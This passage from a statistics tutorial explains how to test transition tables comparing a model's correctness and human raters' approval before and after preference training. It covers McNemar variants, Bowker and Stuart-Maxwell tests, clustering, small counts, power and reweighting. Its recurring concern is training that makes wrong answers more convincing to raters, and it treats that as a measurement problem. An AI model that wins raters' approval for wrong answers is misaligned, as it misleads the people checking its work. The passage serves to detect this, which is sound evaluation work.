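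These formulas assume that the items are a simple random sample of questions. An overall approval test on Wen and colleagues' data would have to use their weights. The both-wrong comparison doesn't need the weights if every both-wrong item had the same chance of selection.

### What a non-significant change in accuracy leaves open

McNemar's test on correctness compares the number of fixed answers with the number of broken ones, so a large p-value is not evidence that training broke nothing. If training fixes 500 answers and breaks 500, the statistic is zero, the same as if it fixed one and broke one. In Table B, the p-value is 0.65, but 36 of the 100 answers that were correct before training are now wrong.

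In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested methods for correcting specifications, which are formal versions of reasoning problems. They compared accuracy using exact McNemar tests and separately measured the share of correct specifications that each method broke. A language model that reviewed and rewrote the specifications without outside checks broke 11.8% of the correct ones, while their own method, which relies on fixed checks, broke 1.3%.

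A large p-value does not show that overall accuracy stayed the same, since the true change may be too small for the sample to detect. To argue that there was no serious net loss, evaluators can set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the whole interval for the net change lies above it. This check covers only the net change. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 5 points. Replacing one of two human readers with an AI system changed the share of cancers detected by 1.2 points, with an interval of −0.7 to 3.2, which ruled out a loss of 5 points. With the same margin, Table A would pass because its interval goes down only to −2.8, while Table B would fail because its interval goes down to −6.5, although both tables have the same gain in accuracy.

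### A one-sided test for damage

Kübler and colleagues adapted McNemar's test to check whether compression makes a model worse. Of the b + c answers that changed between right and wrong, they count those that went from right to wrong. The p-value is the chance of getting at least that many heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Because they test only for damage, their p-value is half that of the exact two-sided test whenever more answers got worse than improved.

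In two compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similar shares of answers changed between right and wrong, but only one version lost accuracy. In the first, 8.7% of answers changed and accuracy rose by 0.04 points (p = 0.60). In the second, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

The most sensitive result came from a 70-billion-parameter model tested on 20,282 questions. One form of compression lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points, from 57.15% to 56.87%. About 850 answers changed between right and wrong, with about 58 more becoming wrong than becoming right. The one-sided test on all the questions pooled gave a p-value of 0.025.

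That detection is less secure than it sounds, because Kübler and colleagues ran three tests and flag a model if any of them gives a p-value below 0.05. Besides the pooled test, they ran one for the worst single task (p = 0.046) and one that combined separate p-values from each task (p = 0.076). Their rule could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. Multiplying the smallest p-value by three, a standard correction for three tests, gives 0.075. The drop is therefore significant at the 5% level only if they had chosen the pooled test as their main one beforehand.

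A one-sided test makes sense when the only question is whether accuracy fell after preference training. Approval of wrong answers could rise or fall, so a two-sided test is safer there. Evaluators should choose the test before they see the counts, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the actual false-alarm rate.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions whose outcome is unlikely to change, since these lengthen the evaluation but add no information about a change in accuracy. They cut one large benchmark almost in half and kept 86 to 89% of the changed answers. Removing these questions would be a mistake for a full transition table, because questions that the earlier model always gets wrong would be among the first removed, and they supply many of the both-wrong items that raters need to judge.

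### Two tests of the full table

Bowker's test, published in 1948, extends McNemar's idea to tables with more than two states. It takes each pair of opposite cells, such as WA to WR and WR to WA, and checks whether the two counts balance. As *A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance* (2024) puts the hypothesis, an item that lands in either cell of a pair has a probability of one half of being in each. Four states make six pairs. Bowker's statistic is the sum of their six McNemar statistics, with one degree of freedom for each pair:

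| Opposite moves | Table A: counts | Table A: statistic | Table B: counts | Table B: statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA to CR, CR to CA | 5, 10 | 1.7 | 2, 4 | 0.7 |
| CA to WA, WA to CA | 5, 4 | 0.1 | 26, 6 | 12.5 |
| CA to WR, WR to CA | 2, 6 | 2.0 | 2, 28 | 22.5 |
| CR to WA, WA to CR | 1, 1 | 0.0 | 4, 1 | 1.8 |
| CR to WR, WR to CR | 2, 3 | 0.2 | 4, 5 | 0.1 |
| WA to WR, WR to WA | 5, 26 | 14.2 | 5, 4 | 0.1 |
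| All six pairs | | 18.2 | | 37.7 |

With 6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.006 for Table A and about one in a million for Table B. Several of these cells have small counts, so the p-values are approximate.

The Stuart-Maxwell test checks whether the margins match, meaning that each state has the same expected total before and after training. The manual for Stata's *symmetry*, a command in a statistics package, gives the statistic as:

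d′ V⁻¹ d

Here *d* lists the changes in the state totals, and *V* describes how much they vary by chance. The four changes must add up to zero, so one is redundant and the test has 3 degrees of freedom. The statistic is 17.8 for Table A and 23.0 for Table B. These values differ even though the tables have identical margins, because *V* depends on how many items moved between each pair of states. Separate averages are therefore not enough to calculate the statistic.

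With only two states, the Stuart-Maxwell and Bowker tests both reduce to McNemar's test, but with more states they can disagree. Suppose that 20 items move from CA to WA, 20 from WA to WR and 20 from WR to CA, and nothing else changes. Each of these states loses 20 items and gains 20, so the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is zero, and McNemar's tests also show no change in accuracy or approval. Between each pair of these states, however, items move in only one direction, so Bowker's statistic is 60.

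Small shifts towards a single state can have the opposite effect. Suppose that each of the other three states sends 10 items to CA and receives 3 back, while all other moves balance. Both test statistics are then 11.3, but the Stuart-Maxwell test has 3 degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.01, while Bowker's test has 6 degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.08. The documentation for *SquareTable.symmetry* in the Python library statsmodels describes the test of matching margins as the more direct generalisation of McNemar's test. But Bowker's test is more useful for a transition table, because training can rearrange the items while leaving the margins almost unchanged.

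Both tests give significant results for both invented tables, even though the tables have very different patterns, and neither test identifies a cause. The six separate statistics show where the imbalance is. In Table A, most of it lies between WA and WR. In Table B, it comes from items moving from WR to CA and from CA to WA. But no test on the counts alone can rule out differences between raters as the cause.

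### When items are not independent

The coin-toss argument is valid only if each discordant item is a separate toss. If five questions concern the same passage and the later model invents one persuasive quotation from it, all five results may change in the same direction. A rater who approves almost everything can also affect dozens of items. McNemar's test would count each of these items as independent evidence and overstate the certainty.

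Miller measured how much the standard error of a single model's accuracy grows after allowing for questions that share a passage. It tripled on a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but grew by only 10% on another reading test.

A difference between two models may be less affected, because a hard passage lowers both scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined paired differences on a benchmark with 14 subjects, using the "design effect", the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of questions needed:

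design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

Across nine pairs of similarly ranked models, the median variance inflation from grouping questions by subject was 1.88, which makes standard errors about 37% larger. For one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, even a within-subject correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles the number of questions needed. Estimates based on only 14 subjects are quite uncertain.

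#### Adjusting McNemar's test

Durkalski and colleagues proposed an adjustment that treats each cluster as one piece of evidence. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used it to compare the answers of 33 cancer patients with those of a relative. Each pair of people answered many of the same yes-or-no questions, so their answers were not independent. The adjusted statistic is:

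[Σ (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ [(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]²

For cluster *k*, bₖ and cₖ are the numbers of moves in each direction, and nₖ is the number of items. If every cluster contains one item, the formula reduces to McNemar's statistic.

Suppose the 86 both-wrong items in Table A come from 43 passages with two questions each. In 13 passages both wrong answers gain approval, in two passages both lose it, and in one passage a single answer loses it. The totals are still 26 gains and 5 losses, but the statistic falls from 14.2 to 7.2. The paired interval widens from 12.8–36.0 to 8.2–40.7 points under Miller's version for clustered questions. The rise in approval is still significant, though much less certain.

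This adjusted statistic cannot exceed the number of clusters, so with three passages it cannot reach 3.84, however many questions each passage has. More generally, these methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) used simulations to show that standard large-sample intervals fail on small evaluations with clustered questions.

#### Allowing for raters as well as passages

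Raters are harder to handle because an item usually has two, one for each answer. Warren and colleagues had pairs of readers settle difficult screening cases, and used a version of McNemar's test that treated each pair as a cluster. This test accounts for the readers' habits but still allows only one kind of grouping.

A mixed model can include several kinds at once. It estimates the effect of training while allowing for differences between questions, passages and raters:

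log-odds of approval = model effect + question effect + passage effect + rater effect

A mixed model needs an effect for each question to preserve the pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 questions. When the analysis allowed only for each question's subject, the standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, close to the figure for unpaired data. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the ordinary paired figure of 1.28. Mixed models can also miss clustering. In an early version of a simulation with weakly clustered yes-or-no data, the software estimated the variation between clusters as zero even though clusters were present.

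Resampling requires fewer assumptions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, repeatedly draws whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. To account for variation among raters too, an evaluator can resample both items and raters, then weight each verdict by the number of times its item was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. This interval tends to be slightly too wide.

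Radiologists have long faced the same problem when several readers judge the same scans. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) describes methods whose conclusions extend to both new readers and new cases. Conclusions from the t-tests by Wen and colleagues extend only to new raters, and those from McNemar's test extend only to new questions. A claim that the later model would mislead other people on other questions needs an analysis that extends to both. Any such analysis will be imprecise with only 10 raters, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, no matter how many programs each person judges.

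### Choosing the tests in advance

A transition table allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without correction, at least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Among the six real models, 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant before correction and 3 after.

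Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant. The correction has to include every test the evaluators ran, not only those they decide to report.

For a table like A or B, a sensible plan would be:

1. Test approval on the both-wrong items.
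2. Test correctness, and compare the interval with a loss that the evaluators set in advance.
3. Test approval on all items.
4. Run Bowker's test on the full table.

The evaluators then apply Holm's method to all four p-values. If Bowker's test remains significant, they test each of the six pairs of opposite cells and correct those p-values in the same way. They should settle the gold labels before looking at any verdicts, because the labels determine which items count as both wrong. If items share passages, the adjusted statistic replaces McNemar's. For Bowker's test, the evaluators can generate chance results by randomly swapping the "earlier" and "later" labels, keeping all items from the same passage together in each swap.

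In Table A, every result except the change in correctness remains significant, and the only unbalanced pair is WA and WR. In Table B, the rise in approval and Bowker's test remain significant. In the follow-up, more items move from WR to CA than from CA to WR, and more move from CA to WA than from WA to CA. Without the fourth test, an evaluator with Table B would know that approval rose but would have no significant result to explain why.

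Evaluators will often notice other patterns, such as newly approved errors that all concern the same subject. Warren and colleagues labelled their comparisons between patient subgroups exploratory because they had not designed the study to test them. Patterns first noticed in a finished table need the same label until evaluators have tested them on new questions.

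## Small counts and how to handle them

Filling in Table A would take 400 verdicts, because raters judge two answers to each of the 200 questions. But 9 of its 16 cells hold five items or fewer, 28 in total. Table B also has nine such cells. Even with 1,000 questions in the same proportions as Table A, the two smallest cells would have only about five items each.

### What goes wrong

Formulas that work for large counts can give impossible values for small ones. The CA to WR cell in Table A has 2 items, or 1% of the total, and the usual large-sample interval for that percentage runs from −0.4% to 2.4%. The Wilson interval for proportions, which never goes below zero, runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, large-sample 95% intervals for a model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals came close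 to 95%.

Ratios of small counts are even less reliable. In Table A, training broke three answers that had been correct but rejected. Raters rejected two of the wrong answers that replaced them and approved one, so they caught twice as many of these errors as they missed. If they had approved one more, the ratio would be reversed. Raters approved six of all ten broken answers, and even there the Wilson interval for the approval rate runs from 31% to 83%.

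A table with many small counts also tends to contain one that looks surprising only by chance. Suppose nine cells each have a true average of 2 items. The chance that a given cell reaches 5 or more is about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the nine does is about 39%. A reader who picks out the most striking cell after seeing the table may therefore be trying to explain chance variation.

Small samples exaggerate the effects they detect. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagine that 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A sample of 100 people would give a significant result more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30%. With 25 people, a significant result requires a split of at least 18 to 7, or 72%, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true 65%. The same arithmetic applies to 25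 discordant pairs in a transition table.

### Four versions of McNemar's test

McNemar's test treats each discordant pair as a coin toss. With *b* moves in one direction and *c* in the other, statisticians calculate the p-value in several ways:

- The uncorrected version compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with the chi-squared distribution.
- The continuity-corrected version uses (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). Subtracting 1 allows for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the chi-squared curve is smooth.
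- The exact version uses the coin tosses directly. Its p-value is twice the chance that b + c fair tosses give the smaller count of heads or fewer.
- The mid-p version takes the exact p-value and subtracts the chance of getting exactly the observed count.

If *b* and *c* are equal, the exact p-value is 1 and the mid-p value is 1 minus half the chance of that count.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare versions of the test using a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed overreactive airways and one child recovered from them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, these eight changes would be like eight coin tosses, which have 256 equally likely outcomes, 1 with no heads and 8 with one head. The exact p-value is therefore 2 × 9/256, or 0.070. Subtracting 8/256 gives a mid-p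 value of 0.039. The uncorrected version gives 0.034, so the result is significant at the 5% level in the mid-p and uncorrected versions but not in the others.

The exact test is strict because few p-values are possible with so few pairs. If all eight children had changed in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.008. The next possible value, for a seven-to-one split, is 0.070. With eight discordant pairs, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate therefore has a rate of only 0.8%. One more pair can make a large difference. In an example from Vaccarino and colleagues, 8 answers were fixed and 1 was broken, and the exact p-value is 0.039.

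Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios in which the true rates before and after were equal. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes, from 10 to 100 matched pairs, with various success rates and degrees of association between the two outcomes. They counted every possible table, so their results contain no simulation error.

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | p-value for 7 against 1 |
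|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.3% | 5.37% | 0.034 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 0.077 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 0.070 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0.039 |

The uncorrected test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. Surprisingly, this happened more often with 65 to 100 pairs (52% of scenarios) than with 10 to 30 (4%). The averages give a lot of weight to success rates near 0% or 100%, where changes are rare, and Fagerland and colleagues expect false-alarm rates in typical studies to be closer to 5%.

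They recommend the mid-p test, or the uncorrected one if a false-alarm rate slightly above 5% is acceptable, and advise against ever using the exact or corrected versions. That advice is sound for most transition tables, but the mid-p test does not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5% at every number of discordant pairs. With exactly eight pairs, a 7 to 1 split is significant and the false-alarm rate is 7.0%. The rate is 1.6% with seven pairs and 3.9% with nine. The overall rate stays below 5% because the number of discordant pairs varies from study to study. An evaluator who needs a strict limit at every count, perhaps because a significant result would block a release, has a good reason to accept the exact test's lower power.

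Some recent AI papers still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject, which makes real differences harder to detect. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows an older rule of using the corrected test for 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact test for fewer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected test throughout.

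The choice of version matters less with larger samples. In simulations with 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that every version had a false-alarm rate within about one point of 5%, although the exact and corrected versions detected real differences about 3 points less often. Borderline results can still depend on the version. For two models whose accuracy differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, the p-value was 0.049 in the uncorrected version and 0.054 in the exact one. The worst case for Wen and colleagues' programming task is also significant in the uncorrected version but not in the exact one, and its mid-p value is about 0.043. Evaluators should therefore state in advance which version they will use.

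### The fewest discordant pairs that can be significant

If all *n* discordant pairs go the same way, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ and the mid-p value is (1/2)ⁿ:

| Discordant pairs, all one way | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to fall below 0.05, and the mid-p test needs five. With fewer pairs, the result cannot be significant, so a non-significant p-value provides no information about the effect of training. In Table A, CR to WA and WA to CR contain 2 items together, and CR to WR and WR to CR contain 5, so an exact test of either pair of cells would be pointless.

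Correcting for several tests raises the minimum number of discordant pairs needed for significance. An evaluator who tests all six pairs of opposite cells has to multiply the smallest p-value by six, so the uncorrected value must be below 0.0083 to stay under 0.05. That takes at least eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction, with the exact test and seven with mid-p.

### Empty cells

A transition can occur at a low rate and still leave an empty cell. If its true rate is 1.5%, the chance that it never occurs in 200 items is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1.5% is about the highest rate compatible with an empty cell at the 95% level. In general, after zero events in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit is about 3/n, provided that *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this rule to surgeons who report operations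 without complications.

The right value of *n* depends on the claim. If the CA to WA cell of a 200-item table were empty, up to about 1.5% of all questions could still make that move. But if the CA row had 70 items, the limit for a question that starts in CA would be 3/70, or about 4%. For a claim about broken answers, the denominator can be smaller still. If raters had caught all ten broken answers in Table A, the true approval rate for broken answers could still be as high as 26%. (The exact calculation is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), because ten cases are too few for the rule of three.)

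The usual large-sample interval is useless here. It has zero width when the count is zero, as if the evaluators were certain.

### Merging cells

Merging small cells gives larger counts, but some merges remove the distinction that evaluators built the table to see:

| Cells merged | Table A | Table B | What the merged count hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| WR to CA and WR to WA | 32 | 32 | Whether the newly approved answer is correct |
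| WR to WA and CA to WA | 31 | 30 | Whether the earlier answer was already wrong |
| CA to CA and CA to WA | 63 | 66 | Whether training broke an answer that raters approved both times |
| CA to WA and CR to WA | 6 | 30 | Whether raters had approved the earlier, correct answer |

Any of the first three merges makes Tables A and B look almost the same. The fourth loses some information about which answers people had relied on, but it still shows that Table B has five times as many broken answers that a rater approved as Table A.

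For studying persuasion, it is reasonable to merge the 16 cells into 10. The both-correct and both-wrong blocks each have three groups: items that gained approval, items that lost it and items whose verdict stayed the same. The fixed and the broken answers are each split only by the later verdict. With this grouping, the smallest group in Table A grows from 1 item to 4.

Evaluators should write down their rules for small counts before they see the data, because someone who merges cells afterwards can keep trying combinations until one is significant. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published their rules in *Qistas* before running any model. They plan to test whether language models treat different Iraqi social groups alike, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. They will run their main tests on pairs pooled across subject areas. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, their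 analysis software reports an interval and labels the sample insufficient.

A rule for choosing which pairs of opposite cells to test can safely depend on the total number of items in each pair. The coin-toss argument holds for any total, so the total does not favour either direction. For example, evaluators could decide in advance to test only pairs with at least 10 items in total. That would leave two pairs to test in Table A and two in Table B, and the correction would be milder than for six pairs.

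### Smoothing and its dependence on the prior

Another way to handle small counts is to add a few imaginary items to each cell, which pulls extreme percentages towards the middle. In Bayesian statistics, these items represent a prior, a belief about the rates before seeing the data. For tables with four cells, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses a uniform prior, which adds one item to each cell. It recommends this approach because the intervals stay accurate for small samples and the method also works for quantities that are not simple averages.

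In a table with sixteen cells, the number of imaginary items added to each cell can noticeably change the estimates. Adding one to each cell of a 200-item table raises the total to 216, so an empty cell gets an estimated rate of 1/216, or 0.46%. Adding a sixteenth of an item to each cell, or one item in total, gives 0.03%. The first estimate is about 15 times the second, although both choices add the same amount to every cell. In Table A, adding one to each cell would raise the share of items in the nine smallest cells from 14% to 17%.

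Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can matter when a count is zero. They consider a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Different "noninformative" priors give upper 95% limits for the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. With only 10 patients, the top of the range would be 24%. They prefer to base the prior on real information. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that rate gives an upper limit of 0.11%.

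They also warn that a deliberately high estimate is not always the cautious one. In a newborn screening programme, about 13,000 healthy babies tested negative before the first baby tested positive. That baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder if the test's false-positive rate was at the upper limit from the rule of three, but a 5.3% chance under their own best estimate of the rate, which was lower. Smoothing a transition table can mislead in a similar way. If three items move from WR to WA and none from WA to WR, adding one to each count makes the split 4 to 1, which understates the growth in persuasive errors if the true rate of losses is close to zero.

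*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* defends uniform priors on the grounds that they keep anyone's expectations about a particular model out of the result. It also reports that its intervals generally performed no worse than large-sample ones, even when the prior was a poor match. These are good reasons to smooth a headline rate such as accuracy, where the few imaginary items added by the prior barely change the result, but they are weaker reasons to smooth rare cells. Evaluators who smooth rare cells should also print the raw counts and show the result under at least two priors.

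### Planning for enough discordant pairs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For McNemar's test, power depends on the number of discordant pairs and how unevenly they split, so a large evaluation can have little power if few outcomes change. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated the split needed for 80% power with the exact test:

| Discordant pairs | True split needed |
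|---|---|
| 6 | 96 to 4 |
| 9 | 91 to 9 |
| 15 | 84 to 16 |
| 20 | 80 to 20 |
| 25 | 77 to 23 |

They therefore raised the number of prompt pairs for measuring refusals from 30 to 50. If 30% of those are discordant, that gives 15, enough to detect only a very lopsided pattern.

The same table can be used to plan a test of approval on both-wrong items. In Table A, 31 of the 200 items were wrong both times and their verdict changed, so about 160 questions would produce 25 discordant pairs. Only 9 items in Table B met both conditions, so producing 25 pairs would take about 560 questions.

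For a change in an overall rate, such as accuracy, there is a simple approximation. The smallest change that a study can detect with 80% power is:

2.8 × √(share of items that are discordant / N)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to AI systems that answer questions about videos. In one comparison on 200 questions, 18 answers changed in one direction and 17 in the other, so the study could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. In comparisons where only 2.5 to 7.5% of answers changed in either direction, the threshold was about 3 to 5 points.

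By the same formula, evaluators could detect a change in accuracy as small as about 7 points in a study like the one in Table A, and about 12 points in one like that in Table B. To detect a 2-point change, they would need roughly 2,350 questions with Table A's turnover and 7,450 with Table B's.

Fagerland and colleagues give illustrative sample sizes for 80% power:

| True change in the rate | Uncorrected | Mid-p | Exact | Continuity-corrected |
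|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 103 | 104 | 113 | 114 |
| 25 points | 42 | 43 | 49 | 50 |
| 35 points | 23 | 24 | 27 | 28 |

They warn against using these figures to plan a study, because the figures are averages over 15 different situations and are meant only for comparing the tests. The number of items needed depends on the share that are discordant. For a 15-point change, it is about 62 if a fifth of the items are discordant and about 167 if half are.

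Card and colleagues recommend simulation instead. An evaluator assumes a true difference and a rate of agreement between the models, generates thousands of artificial datasets, runs the planned test on each and counts the significant results. Repeating this with different assumptions shows how much the answer depends on them. A simulation can also account for questions that share a passage, which the simple formula ignores. Earlier data can supply the agreement rate. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, agreement between pairs of models on the validation questions correlated at 0.99 with their agreement on the test questions.

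The assumed difference should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. Card and colleagues and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* both warn against calculating a finished study's power from the difference it found. That calculation only restates the p-value.

Repeating the training cannot make up for testing on too few questions. In *BanglishDepYT*, Roy, Sharif and Islam (2026) trained a system for detecting depression in Bengali comments ten times and compared it with a baseline on the same 150 comments. The improvement was significant across the ten runs (p = 0.0013), but McNemar's test on the individual comments gave p = 0.170. The runs are evidence that the new training method reliably does better on those comments, but the researchers ask for a larger test set before anyone treats the result as settled.

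### Choosing which answers to send to raters

Gold labels often cost less than raters' verdicts, so evaluators can first score a large set of questions for correctness, sort them into four groups (both correct, both wrong, fixed and broken), and then decide how many from each group to send to raters.

Suppose they score 2,000 questions and can afford to have 200 of them rated. A sample in proportion to the groups would include only 16 broken answers. They take 50 from each group instead, choosing at random within it. To estimate a rate for all the questions, they then give each rated item a weight:

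weight = group's share of all questions / group's share of the rated sample

| Group | Share of all questions | Share of sample | Weight | Later answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 50% | 25% | 2.00 | 45 of 50 |
| Both wrong | 30% | 25% | 1.20 | 30 of 50 |
| Fixed | 12% | 25% | 0.48 | 40 of 50 |
| Broken | 8% | 25% | 0.32 | 25 of 50 |

Without weights, the later model's approval rate would be 140 out of 200, or 70%. The weighted count of approvals is 45 × 2.00 + 30 × 1.20 + 40 × 0.48 + 25 × 0.32 = 153.2, so the correct estimate is 76.6%. Wen and colleagues reweighted their verdicts for the same reason.

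Oversampling makes the results for rare groups much more precise. The standard error of the approval rate for broken answers falls from 12.5 points with 16 items to 7.1 points with 50. But the standard error of the overall approval rate rises from 2.8 to 3.1 points, about what a proportional sample of 163 questions would give. The overall rate loses much more precision if evaluators take very few items from a large group. With only 10 both-correct questions in the sample, each would have a weight of 10, and the standard error of the overall rate would be about 5 points even if evaluators split the remaining 190 questions equally among the other groups.

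McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to a weighted sample. For the overall change in approval, evaluators can instead calculate the change within each group and combine the results:

overall change = Σ group share × (gains − losses) / items rated in the group

The variance of this estimate is the sum of each group's variance multiplied by the square of its share.

Evaluators can't oversample newly approved wrong answers, because they don't learn the verdicts until the raters have finished. But they can oversample the both-wrong items, which include all such answers. If the study's main purpose is a comparison within that group, most of the rating budget should go to those items.

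## Changes that would appear without any training

If evaluators filled in a transition table using two runs of the same model, many items would still get a different grade on the second run, because the model may answer differently and a different rater may judge the answer. A mistake in the gold label can also put an item in the wrong cell. A table for preference training includes these changes along with the effects of training.

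### Unchanged models that change their answers

Because models choose their words partly at random, a model has some chance *c* of answering a given question correctly. Two independent runs of the same model will differ in correctness with probability 2c(1 − c). A question that the model gets right 70% of the time will change between right and wrong in 42% of comparisons, and it is as likely to look fixed as broken.

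A model's answers can change between runs even when it does not pick words at random. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 1.3% of its answers changed between correct and wrong. Between 2.4% and 2.8% changed when they ran the model with different software, on one chip instead of eight, or on a different type of chip. These changes come from rounding. With 16-bit numbers, the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks.

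The model was also run ten times on a large benchmark with some randomness switched on. About 20% of answers flipped each time, but the setting had been chosen to produce roughly that rate, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Even then, the answers to 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never flipped.

Other recent results vary widely in how many problems change outcome between runs. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of writing machine-checked proofs for advanced mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43, 44 and 43 of 72 problems in three runs, and only three problems changed outcome. *SWE-Proof* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times on 500 software problems. The model's scores stayed between 84.4% and 86.0%, but 54 problems changed outcome at least once. In a harder setting, where the model had to write a formal specification that AI judges would accept, 243 problems changed outcome, though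 some of that instability may have come from the judges.

*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tested ten models on particle physics software, and 49 of 280 model-task pairs changed between pass and fail over five identical runs. *XRepoSkill* (2026) ran an unchanged coding agent four times on long tasks. The agent solved 77.9% of them at least once but only 17.7% every time. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a set of multiple-choice questions that models answer using a scientific simulator. Over four runs of GPT-5.1, 59% of the questions flipped.

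More runs give an item more chances to change, so these figures are not directly comparable with each other or with a transition table, which compares two runs. An item solved in *k* of *n* runs has different outcomes in k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of runs. The last column below shows the resulting average share of items whose outcomes would differ between two runs, or a range where the researchers did not report how often each item was solved.

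| Test | Runs | Items that changed in any run | Items that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues, plain rerun | 2 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| *AutoformBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| *SWE-Proof*, ordinary setting | 4 | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 5 | 17.5% | 7 to 10.5% |
| *SWE-Proof*, writing specifications | 4 | 48.6% | 26.9% |
| *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* | 4 | 59% | 30 to 39% |
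| *XRepoSkill*, unchanged agent | 4 | 60.2% | 30 to 39% |

If 12% of items changed between right and wrong after training, as in Table A, that would be far more than chance would produce on the proof problems, but far less than two runs of the same model would produce on the simulator questions. Evaluators therefore have to use their own questions to measure how often answers change without training, and cannot use a rate from another study.

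Some questions are unstable for many models. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) compared the most unstable questions for each of ten model set-ups and found about nine times as much overlap as expected by chance.

Occasionally a whole run fails. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked twelve models to extract information about the 60 questions in a medical exam, and repeated the task three times. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each got every item right in two runs and produced nothing usable in the third. A table comparing a good run with the failed one would show 60 broken answers, all with the same cause. Evaluators should check for missing answers before they count changes.

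### Raters who would disagree anyway

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen rater approves the earlier model's answer to an item, and *q* the chance for the later model's answer. If different raters judge the two answers independently, then across all the both-wrong items:

expected number newly approved = Σ (1 − p)q

expected number newly rejected = Σ p(1 − q)

expected net change = Σ (q − p)

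Table A has 86 both-wrong items. If training made no difference to how convincing these answers are, and p = q = 0.5 for every item, about 21.5 items would gain approval and 21.5 would lose it. The expected net change would be zero, and the actual change would usually be within 13 items of zero. An evaluator who reported only the newly approved answers would appear to have found 21 or 22 errors that training had made convincing.

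Assigning raters at random keeps the net change unbiased, because strict and lenient raters are equally likely to judge either model. But neither the net change nor the gross count of newly approved answers gives the number of items on which the later model's answer is more likely to be approved. The net gain of 21 in Table A could come from 21 items whose chance of approval rose from 0 to 1, or from all 86 items becoming about 24 percentage points more likely to win approval. One verdict per answer isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If only 21 items changed, evaluators should read those answers closely, whereas a small rise on every item would suggest a general change in style.

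The amount of noise depends on how divided raters are about each item. If half of the 86 answers had a 90% chance of approval and the rest had a 10% chance, the overall approval rate would still be 50%, but only about 8 items would move in each direction by chance.

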